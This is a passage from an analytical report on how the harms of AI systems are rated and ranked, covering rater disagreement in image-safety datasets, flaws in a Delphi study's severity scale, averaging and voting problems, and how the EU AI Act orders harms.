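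A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues gives limited evidence on whether the groups differ only in strictness or also in how they rank harms. They repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group's average would probably label unsafe and the others' average would label safe. Women flagged 9 to 14 extra images in each of the three categories, which looks like general strictness. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 extra images in the bias category, about 6 percent of the images in it. They flagged fewer extra images in the other two categories, though those categories are also smaller.

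Professional raters trained in safety policies had judged the same images earlier, and they passed many that the DIVE raters considered harmful, especially stereotypes. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the data, found that for about 25 percent of images, most of the trained raters chose "safe" but the DIVE raters chose "unsafe". In an earlier study of chatbot conversations, experts were stricter than the crowd, so trained raters are not always stricter or more lenient than other people.

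### Strict raters and raters with a different order

Mishra and colleagues developed two measures that separate how strict a rater is from how she ranks harms. Both compare her scores with a reference that labels each image safe or unsafe. The reference can come from the trained raters or the rest of the crowd.

The first, weighted recall area (WRA), measures how well a rater can tell unsafe images from safe ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as failures.

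The second, monotonic precision area (MPA), measures whether each step up the scale means something. Let p(s) be the share of images with score s that the reference marks as unsafe. On a scale from 0 to 4,

MPA = (1/6) × Σ [p(s) − highest p up to score i], summed over every score s and every lower score i,

where 6 is the largest possible total. The calculation skips scores that the rater never used, and a negative result counts as 0. Here are four invented raters who score the same four safe and four unsafe images.

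| Rater | Scores for safe images | Scores for unsafe images | Average | MPA | WRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Gus | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Hana | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ivo | 0, 2, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.19 |

For Fay, the unsafe shares at scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Score 1 adds 0.5, score 2 adds 0.5 + 0, and score 3 adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.5. The total is 3, and 3/6 = 0.5. Gus scores every image one point higher than Fay, and both of his measures are the same as hers. Hana usually tells safe from unsafe, but only half of the images she scores 4 are unsafe, while all of those she scores 1 or 2 are. Ivo puts the images in nearly the opposite order to the reference. Fay, Hana and Ivo judge very differently but have the same average.

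In the DIVE ratings, Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA when compared with the trained raters, but about the same WRA as other groups, much like Hana. They separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups, but their higher scores were a less reliable sign that the trained raters would object. When each group was compared with the rest of the crowd, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures, so the order in which they ranked the images differed most from the crowd's.

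The Black groups did not stand out in this way when the trained raters were the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the professional guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalized groups well. This can be consistent with the finding that trained raters passed many stereotyped images, because they could rank images much as Black raters do but have a higher threshold for calling one unsafe.

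MPA varied more by kind of harm than by ethnicity. With the trained raters as the reference, MPA for the five ethnic groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 for sexual content, from 0.25 to 0.31 for violence and from 0.18 to 0.21 for bias. Mishra and colleagues attribute the low values for bias to how hard bias is to judge objectively. But the trained raters also marked few bias images as unsafe, and MPA cannot rise far when only a small share of the images at each score is marked unsafe.

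A low result on either measure could come from a misread scale, a habit of choosing extreme scores, or a real difference in values, so it does not make someone a bad rater. Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the images to find out which cause applies.

### What raters mean by "safety"

The DIVE raters could also explain their scores in writing, and Wang and colleagues analyzed the 5,372 comments they left. A third of the raters wrote nothing and 90 wrote more than 20 comments each, so the comments overrepresent raters who commented often.

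Many raters brought up things the form did not ask about. Some described their feelings, most often fear, which came up 233 times. Others treated technical flaws as harm and called badly drawn faces disturbing, although one rater wrote that an image was harmless and the man just had a distorted face. Some judged the prompt as well as the picture, noting that a racist request had produced a harmless image. When an image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint, several raters thought people would mistake the paint for blood unless they had read the prompt.

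The comments also suggest that raters implicitly rank harms by severity. When an image contained several problems, nudity often seemed to outweigh stereotypes or violence. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because nudity is easy to recognize, while a stereotype is a matter of degree. If so, the ranking reflects both how bad raters think a problem is and how confident they are that it exists.

The team used an AI model to sort the comments by the moral concerns in moral foundations theory. The model labeled 24 percent of comments as expressing at least one of these concerns. Raters gave higher harm scores to images when their comments mentioned care, equality or purity, and they agreed less about images that prompted comments on care or purity. This fits the view that people have several moral concerns, but raters may also use moral language after deciding that an image is harmful.

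### Group differences beside individual ones

Groups of raters differ, but much less than individuals do. If a woman and a man rate similar images in DIVE, the woman gives the higher score about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups is between Black and white raters, for whom the equivalent figure is 57 percent.

Agreement within groups was low too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.24 among all raters, 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest agreement of any combination of age and ethnicity, at 0.33. Their agreement with raters outside the group was 0.24, so the ratio of inside to outside agreement was 1.38. For East Asian raters aged 44 and over, the ratio was 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Age, gender or ethnicity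 alone is therefore a poor guide to how someone will rate a particular image.

Studies of text have found similar results. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares statistical models with and without the raters' demographics across several datasets. Adding demographics improved the predictions in all but two datasets, but reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5 percent on average. Cultural background also helped predict ratings.

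Some earlier findings may overstate the evidence for group differences because each rater contributes many ratings. If one very strict woman rates 50 comments, a simple analysis treats her ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about women. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) allowed for each rater's personal strictness when analyzing ratings of hateful and offensive text. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect on its own, but some mattered in combination with the text. For example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. The gender comparison in DIVE adjusts for age, ethnicity and topic but not for individual strictness, so its statistical significance may be overstated. Still, with about 300 raters of each gender, a few strict people are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

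Differences between demographic groups of raters can be small overall and still decide borderline cases. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variation in labels for sexist tweets to the tweets themselves. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white rater. At that ratio, if a white rater has a 99 percent chance of calling a blatant tweet sexist, a Black rater has a 99.8 percent chance. If a white rater has a 20 percent chance of calling an ambiguous tweet sexist, a Black rater has a 58 percent chance, a difference large enough to reverse a majority vote.

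Raters' attitudes may influence their judgments of harm more than their demographics do. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted individual toxicity ratings about as well with demographics guessed from raters' survey answers as with their actual demographics. A developer who wants a range of views might therefore do better to recruit raters by their beliefs than by demographics.

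### Alternatives to a majority label

Developers can keep every rating, average them, or train separate systems on different groups' ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on gender-related topics, then trained seven language models on the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's (0.035 lower on the study's toxicity score), but the method of combining ratings made a bigger difference.

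| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about one and a half times as much as taking a majority vote did. Part of the advantage may come from having more training data, and majority voting did badly at least partly because raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses. But averaging also leaves only one rating per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping them all. An average still reflects a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote discards.

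These results do not show that the minority's views shaped the trained models. An AI model scored the toxicity, and a system's toxicity score can fall without the system becoming more sensitive to what a particular group objects to.

A dataset that keeps every rating also keeps the raters' mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for disagreement: raters misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or raters have different values. To tell these apart, the team trained a simple model on each rater's past labels to find the features that led that person to answer "unsafe". They applied this method to 350 chatbot conversations from the collection introduced in *DICES Dataset* (2023), each rated by 123 people.

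Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, a mistake that better instructions would fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not clearly cover. Ratings also differed by generation. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

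To handle disagreements over values, Oesterling and colleagues propose adding each underrepresented group's distinctive reasons for answering "unsafe" to the majority's reasons. In the invented example above, the system would then flag stereotypes because Dina and Eli do. But the method only adds reasons to answer "unsafe", so it doesn't help a group that considers an image harmless when the majority objects. Each added reason also makes the system more likely to refuse requests that most people consider innocent.

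Disagreement remains when AI models replace human raters. When Oesterling and colleagues had five AI models label responses about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small AI model to rate the DIVE images from the viewpoint of each demographic group. Its scores correlated at about 0.23 with the group's own, compared with 0.02 when the instructions mentioned no group. However, only the instructions that named a group explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, so the improvement may have come from that explanation.

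## What severity scales, averages and consensus rounds conceal

A ranking of AI harms depends partly on how researchers define the levels of harm and how they combine people's answers. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is a good test case because the team published its severity scale, its consensus rule and many of the experts' comments. On its scale, a financial loss can count as much as a million deaths. Its averages may hide opposing camps. The team did not apply its consensus rule to severity.

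### One scale for ten kinds of harm

The scale has five levels and defines each one for ten kinds of harm. The table gives shortened definitions for five of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Discrimination | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
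| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
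| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can end | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

"Minor" harm includes systemic discrimination, and crippling injuries if nobody dies. "Severe" harm includes the deaths of up to a million people, an authoritarian takeover, and a loss of $100 million. One expert on power centralization feared that large AI companies would squeeze out new ones such as Safe Superintelligence, and called this "severe" because investors could lose between $100 million and $10 billion.

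The team did not set a price on a life, but the scale implies one. Dividing the financial loss at a given point by the number of deaths at the same point gives these figures:

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
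| Threshold of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The implied price per death falls so far within the "severe" level because that level covers a 10,000-fold range of deaths, from 100 to a million, but only a hundredfold range of financial losses. Matching 100 deaths with a loss of $10 billion, both "severe", implies $100 million per death, while matching a million deaths with a loss of $100 million, also both "severe", implies $100 per death. US regulators typically use more than $10 million per death when they weigh the cost of a safety rule.

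"Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses begin at $100 billion, so losses in between have no level, and one panel member asked which to choose. Catastrophic losses originally began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found this too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team then raised the catastrophic threshold without changing the top of "severe".

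These exchange rates could affect the ratings because experts had to choose the highest level that applied to any kind of harm, as MIT FutureTech explains. Several experts spread the $100 billion over the forecast's five years and argued that scams or cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year. By that reasoning, fraud is already a catastrophe without any deaths, while an expert who thinks about weapons in terms of lives would have to expect more than a million deaths to give the same rating.

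The choice of column also affects how experts rate discrimination. One expert wrote that unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and loans was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year. Over five years that is $10 billion, the top of "severe". Another expert using the discrimination column could have rated the same bias "minor", because that level includes systemic discrimination.

The mean severity score also treats every step between levels as equally large. An expert certain that a risk will do "substantial" harm scores it 3. An expert who sees an even chance of negligible and catastrophic harm also scores it 3, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. If both are thinking of deaths, the first expects at most 99 and the second at least 500,000.

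Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They write that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to count, and may have found the thresholds easier to picture for attacks than for gradual social change. They defend a single scale as necessary for comparing 24 risks, and propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

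### Where the scale came from

The scale's categories come from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It divides AI harms into tangible ones, such as injury and financial loss, and intangible ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Hoffmann and Frase set no levels of severity and left that to future work. Setting them is difficult partly because reasonable people often disagree about what counts as intangible harm. A broken arm is easy to verify, but nobody can directly observe the harm to a child who watches a violent video, even if the child cries.

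Simon Mylius added the levels in 2024 to rate the harm in each report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes how an AI model rates each incident separately in ten categories. He warns, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". His scale can compare the severity of two privacy breaches, but he did not design it to compare a privacy breach with an injury.

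Saeri and colleagues used the scale to compare different kinds of harm. Experts had to choose the highest level reached in any column, so a 4 for money counted the same as a 4 for deaths. The team adjusted some thresholds, but nobody had established that a given level was equally severe in every column.

The Delphi study also applied the scale to totals over five years, whereas Mylius applied it to single incidents. The difference matters for harms that consist of many small losses. If ten million people each lose $10,000 to AI-assisted fraud, each loss is "minor", but the total of $100 billion is "catastrophic". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a newer version of the scale, warns that it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. The newer version also has a category for psychological harm, which the Delphi experts' version lacked.

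Even within a category, ratings of the same incident can differ. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the AI model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents. The gaps were more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in those that depend on numbers. According to MIT, the current model's ratings match the consensus of experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other.

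### Earlier scales for crime and disease

Criminologists have tried to put different kinds of harm on one scale since at least the 1960s. In 1964 Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published an index of delinquency based on ratings by students, police officers and judges. A crime received 26 points for each person killed, 7 for each person who needed a hospital stay, and 1 for each minor injury. Stolen or damaged property added between 1 and 7 points, with 7 for anything above $80,000. Property loss alone could therefore never outweigh a death, whereas a large enough loss can on the Delphi scale.

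Wolfgang's later crime survey covered an even wider range of acts, and Mises Wire lists some of the scores. Running a narcotics ring scored 33.8, almost as much as stabbing someone to death (35.7). An employer's illegal threat to fire workers who joined a union scored 3.2, and consensual sex between two people of the same sex scored 1.3. The last item was included because many states still treated it as a crime in 1977. A scale built from public opinion also reflects the laws and prejudices of its time.

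In a 1974 study by Peter Rossi and colleagues, 200 adults in Baltimore rated the seriousness of 140 crimes. Averages from such surveys are "remarkably stable over time and over subgroups", according to *Beyond Crime Seriousness*, and researchers took this as evidence of a fairly broad consensus. Terance Miethe argued in 1982 that the method might have produced the consensus. He suspected, for example, that references to the law in the instructions influenced the ratings. Other researchers tested this a few years later and found that the instructions were not a major factor.

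Averaging is harder to dismiss as a cause of apparent agreement. Suppose that in each of two cities, half the residents rate tax fraud 2 out of 9 and the other half rate it 8. Both cities average 5, so they seem to agree perfectly, although people within each city disagree sharply. Miethe reanalyzed the Baltimore ratings and, in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime* (1984), distinguished four types of consensus. A finding that people agree about crime therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the type.

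Seriousness also covers more than severity. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025) notes that researchers have traditionally asked how harmful and how wrong a crime is, but have often failed to combine these systematically with intent.

Health statisticians have gone furthest in making their exchange rates explicit. They measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which represents one lost year of healthy life:

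DALYs = years lost to early death + disability weight × years lived with a condition

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If blindness has a weight of 0.2, ten years of blindness count as two DALYs, the same as dying two years early.

Small groups of health professionals supplied the original disability weights in the 1990s. In 2012 Joshua Salomon and colleagues published new ones for 220 health states, using answers from about 30,000 people in five countries and online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

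These surveys suggest that people in very different countries can agree closely when the harms are all of one kind. But the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, which cut its measured burden by two-thirds even though blind people's lives had not changed. One likely reason is that the new question was about health, and a blind person can be otherwise healthy. Eye specialists were able to object because the weights were public.

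DALYs could cover deaths and injuries from AI, and perhaps some psychological harm, but not a stolen election, because asking which of two people is healthier does not help to compare an election with an illness. Researchers could instead ask which of two events people would prefer to prevent, as in the paired choices of *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*. Researchers would then have to publish the resulting exchange rates between harms so that others could challenge them.

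### One average, two camps

The panel's average estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent. Every expert might have given a figure close to that. But if half had said 3 percent and the other half 40 percent, the average would have been the same:

(3 + 40) / 2 = 21.5.

Suppose half of a group puts the chance of an AI harm at 3 percent and the other half puts it at 40 percent. The average, 21.5 percent, would match nobody's view. The first half might accept close monitoring of new AI systems, while the second might want to stop their release. A policy designed for the average could seem excessive to the first half and reckless to the second.

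The median would not solve the problem. In a panel of 121 people, if 61 say 3 percent and 60 say 40 percent, the median is 3 percent. If one person switches from 3 to 40, the median becomes 40 percent.

Saeri and colleagues gave a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for this estimate. The interval does not show directly how far apart the experts were, but it allows a rough estimate of their spread. Half the width of the interval is 4.75 points, and 120 people claimed expertise in this risk, so the standard deviation of their answers was about

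(4.75 / 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 points.

In the invented example with two camps, the figure is only 18.5 points. If only 80 of the 120 specialists answered the question, the estimate for the real panel falls to about 22 points, still above the invented one. The real panel's answers therefore seem to have varied at least as much as the invented panel's, though they may have been spread out rather than split into two groups.

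The method of averaging also matters. Some forecasters average odds instead of percentages, by multiplying them and taking the root. The odds for 3 percent are 3/97, or about 0.031, and for 40 percent they are 40/60, or about 0.667. The combined odds are

√(0.031 × 0.667) ≈ 0.144,

which corresponds to a probability of about 12.6 percent, well below 21.5. Eighteen risks reached 10 percent when Saeri and colleagues averaged the percentages, and some of these might not have reached it with averaged odds. Neither method is simply correct. Averaging percentages gives more influence to people with high estimates, while averaging odds gives a lot of influence to people whose estimates are close to zero.

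### Majority votes that go in a circle

Voting does not avoid the problems of averaging. Suppose three equally large groups rank three harms from worst to least bad:

| Place | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass catastrophe | Discrimination | Job loss |
| 2 | Discrimination | Job loss | Mass catastrophe |
| 3 | Job loss | Mass catastrophe | Discrimination |

Groups 1 and 3 consider mass catastrophe worse than discrimination, so it wins that vote two to one. Groups 1 and 2 consider discrimination worse than job loss, and groups 2 and 3 consider job loss worse than mass catastrophe. Each group's order is consistent, but the majority's order is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

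Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. If the first vote is between discrimination and job loss, discrimination wins and then loses to mass catastrophe. If the first vote is between job loss and mass catastrophe, job loss wins and then loses to discrimination. If the first vote is between mass catastrophe and discrimination, mass catastrophe wins and then loses to job loss.

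Such circles are probably uncommon for AI harms. If three voters each rank three harms at random, a circle appears about one time in 18. Real groups usually agree on parts of the order, which makes circles less likely, but longer lists of harms make them more likely.

A points system always produces a result, but the result can depend on which harms are on the list. Suppose three members of a five-person panel rank weapons first, power centralization second and fraud third, while the other two rank power centralization first, fraud second and weapons third. If a harm gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, power centralization beats weapons by 7 points to 6. If fraud is taken off the list and nobody changes their mind about the other two harms, weapons beats power centralization by 8 points to 7.

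- Weapons: 3 × 2 = 6 points
- Power centralization: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points
- Fraud: 2 × 1 = 2 points

Power centralization comes first. If the organizers remove fraud from the list, weapons beats power centralization by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either harm. How researchers divide harms into categories can therefore change the order of the top harms.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can do all of the following at once: accept every possible set of rankings, always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid giving one person all the power. This result doesn't apply to ratings such as the Delphi severity scores, because they contain more information than a ranking. But averaging them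 runs into the problem of the scale again, because an average makes sense only if a 4 means the same thing to everyone and for every kind of harm.

### Whether repeated rounds create agreement

Critics of the Delphi method argue that it produces artificial agreement, because some participants follow the majority and others tire of defending an unpopular answer and drop out.

A panel can look more united just because some members leave. Suppose 60 experts rate a harm 4 and 40 rate it 2. If half of the second group drops out, the share who chose 4 rises from 60 to 75 percent, although nobody has changed their rating. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. Michal Bardecki found in a 1984 study of another Delphi panel that people with more extreme views were more likely to leave, but these 58 may simply have been busy.

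The best evidence for pressure to conform comes from giving panels false feedback. In a 1971 Delphi study on the goals of an education school, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told the panel that others had given a high rating to an item they had rated low. The panel's ratings of that item then rose well above average. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg concluded that Delphi panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, and found no evidence that they are more accurate than other groups.

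A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright was more favorable to Delphi panels. It found them more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one, again with two ties. One explanation is that people who know the answer tend to keep it while those who are unsure move toward them, in which case growing agreement is a sign that the panel is learning.

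That defense works best for questions with a right answer, because researchers can check whether the panel moved toward it. Many of the studies in the review used such questions, often with students rather than experts. A panel's estimate of how many people a faulty medical system would kill may improve over several rounds. But no later event can show whether the panel was right to consider those deaths worse than a rigged election, so agreement about that could come from good arguments or from pressure.

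The experts' comments in the study by Saeri and colleagues suggest that some learned from the others and some resisted the majority view. After reading the others' reasons, one expert raised the education sector's rating from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable and explained how AI tools could combine students' private data. Another, who rated every actor as at least highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". A third thought the majority was making a category error by holding governments responsible for AI-assisted fraud, and compared this to holding judges responsible for crimes.

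These comments show that some people were persuaded by reasons and that others resisted the majority. They don't show how common either was, because the team chose the excerpts partly for clarity and variety. An experiment could separate persuasion from conformity by showing one group of panelists only the others' reasons, a second group only their ratings, and a third group neither. If ratings alone moved people as much as reasons did, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

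The experts did not reach agreement on severity, despite any pressure to do so. This counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that a Delphi study will produce agreement on almost anything.

### What counted as consensus

Saeri and colleagues set a strict rule for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible. At least 90 percent of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to be exactly on it. A supplement to the study gives the second figure as more than 50 percent, and some captions include only the first condition.

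The differences between these versions matter. Here are three invented panels of 100 experts, all with a median of 4:

| Panel | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Rated 1 or 2 | More than 60% on median | More than 50% on median | First condition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 65 | 10 | 5 | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| B | 20 | 55 | 20 | 5 | No consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
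| C | 30 | 35 | 31 | 4 | No consensus | No consensus | Consensus |

Panel C is split almost equally among three ratings, but it would pass if the first condition were the only one. The supplement cites this kind of split as a reason for the second condition.

The rule may also help explain why the panel reached consensus mostly at the extremes. A median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which almost automatically meets the 50 percent version of the second condition. A median of 3 doesn't require half of them to have chosen 3. The rule cannot fully explain the pattern, though, because the first condition is harder to meet at the extremes. Only two ratings fall within one point of 5, compared with three for a median of 3.

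The team asked each expert to spread points over several severity levels, because a single rating would have hidden how uncertain the expert was. It did not apply a consensus rule to severity, because it considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for such answers.

Another way to measure agreement is to count the points that two experts place on the same levels. An expert who is certain of "substantial" harm and one who divides the points equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic" have an overlap of 0 out of 100, although both have a mean of 3. An average overlap for each risk would have shown which severity scores reflect a shared view. Without such a measure, it would be a mistake to call the severity ranking a consensus rather than an average of expert opinions.

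### Delphi studies that look for disagreement

Some Delphi studies do not aim for consensus. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions with no single correct answer. The organizers recruit people with different interests and opinions, ask them to judge several options, and use the later rounds to bring out the assumptions behind their disagreements. The result is a set of positions with the arguments for each.

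In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used this method to study the future of AI governance in Europe. Of the 203 experts they invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Respondents separately rated how probable and how desirable various developments were, and explained their answers. The policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a greater say, were often those they considered less likely. A single question about "importance" could have hidden this gap.

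The team also asked about risks to democratic societies. Concentration of power worried 55 percent of the respondents, disinformation 46 percent, algorithmic discrimination 41 percent and economic disruption 32 percent. Only 22 people answered in that round, so a difference of about two people separated the top two risks. Several respondents wrote that near- and medium-term risks concerned them more than extinction. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, so the panel was less varied than a Policy Delphi should be.

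Ojanen and colleagues changed the usual procedure in ways that reduced the pressure to agree. They did not show the panel the full first-round results, and they let new people join the second round, in which only 12 of the 19 respondents were returning. These changes also gave respondents less opportunity to answer one another's arguments, which made the study more like two related surveys. The team dropped ranking questions after the first round because respondents found some of them difficult and considered many of the options equally important.

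Even this study used labels for consensus. The team called consensus low if more than 60 percent of respondents chose either of two neighboring ratings, such as 4 or 5, medium if more than 70 percent did, and high if more than 80 percent did. An item on which 65 percent chose 4 or 5 and everyone else chose 1 would count as low consensus for Ojanen and colleagues but would fail Saeri and colleagues' rule. Comparing the two studies by counting the items with "consensus" would mostly be comparing their definitions.

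A Policy Delphi on the severity of AI harms could ask experts to compare specific events, such as a data leak that affects a million people and an accident that kills ten. The organizers would publish the main positions, the reasons for them and how many people held each, so two camps at 3 and 40 percent would be reported separately. For remaining disagreements, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design a study to test their claims. That could help with disputes about facts, such as how likely an attack is, but less with disputes about values.

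## Whose ordering is written into laws and company rules

Governments and companies differ on which harms they put first. The European Union (EU) sets its highest fines for AI that manipulates people, watches them or makes sexual images of them. For the most advanced AI models, rules from the EU, American states and the companies themselves mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Discrimination became less prominent in several of these texts in 2025, and none of them puts job loss near the top.

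Readers have to infer a law's ranking of harms from what it bans, how large its fines are, how quickly companies must report an accident and how many deaths it counts as a catastrophe. Each of these also depends on things other than severity, and two of them can imply different rankings within the same law.

### What the EU bans and what it regulates

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from 2025, and lawmakers amended it in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. It bans ten practices:

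- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm (two bans)
- making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (two bans, both new)
- scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and predicting crimes from someone's profile or personality alone (two bans)
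- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, inferring emotions at work or school, using body data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation, and live facial recognition by police in public places (four bans, some with exceptions)

| Rules | Maximum fine | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales | February 2025 (the two new bans: December 2, 2026) |
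| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | €15 million or 3% | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | €15 million or 3% | August 2025 (fines: August 2026) |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. A company with worldwide sales of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €7 billion for selling software that infers office workers' emotions, but at most €3 billion for failing to check whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

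Few people would consider emotion-reading software in offices worse than help with making biological weapons. Lawmakers can ban the software with few drawbacks, but a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses, and other laws already punish people who make biological weapons. The fines are also maximums, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional.

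Lawmakers compared harms more directly in the exceptions for live facial recognition, where they put a threat to life above a loss of privacy. Police may use the technology to search for abduction victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They must weigh the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm they want to prevent against the consequences for people's rights, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

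The high-risk list mainly covers decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a university place, a loan, a welfare benefit or asylum, so discrimination is a central concern. The Act addresses physical injury by covering critical infrastructure and a separate list of products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The high-risk list includes software that chooses which workers to dismiss, but does not cover replacing workers with software. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

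The 2026 amendments changed the order in which these protections take effect. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the rules for hiring, education and policing were due in August 2026, but companies and member states objected that the technical standards were not ready, and lawmakers postponed the rules by 16 months. The bans on sexual images took effect on December 2, 2026, even for systems already on the market, while the Act's main protections against biased hiring software do not apply until December 2027.

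In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), European Union lawmakers cited both severity and likelihood as reasons for changing their minds and adding the new bans. They described non-consensual sexual images as a form of sexual violence that can cause lasting psychological harm, and noted how widely the tools had spread since 2024.

### Reporting deadlines

The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death and a single breach of those laws both qualify, but companies have different amounts of time to report them.

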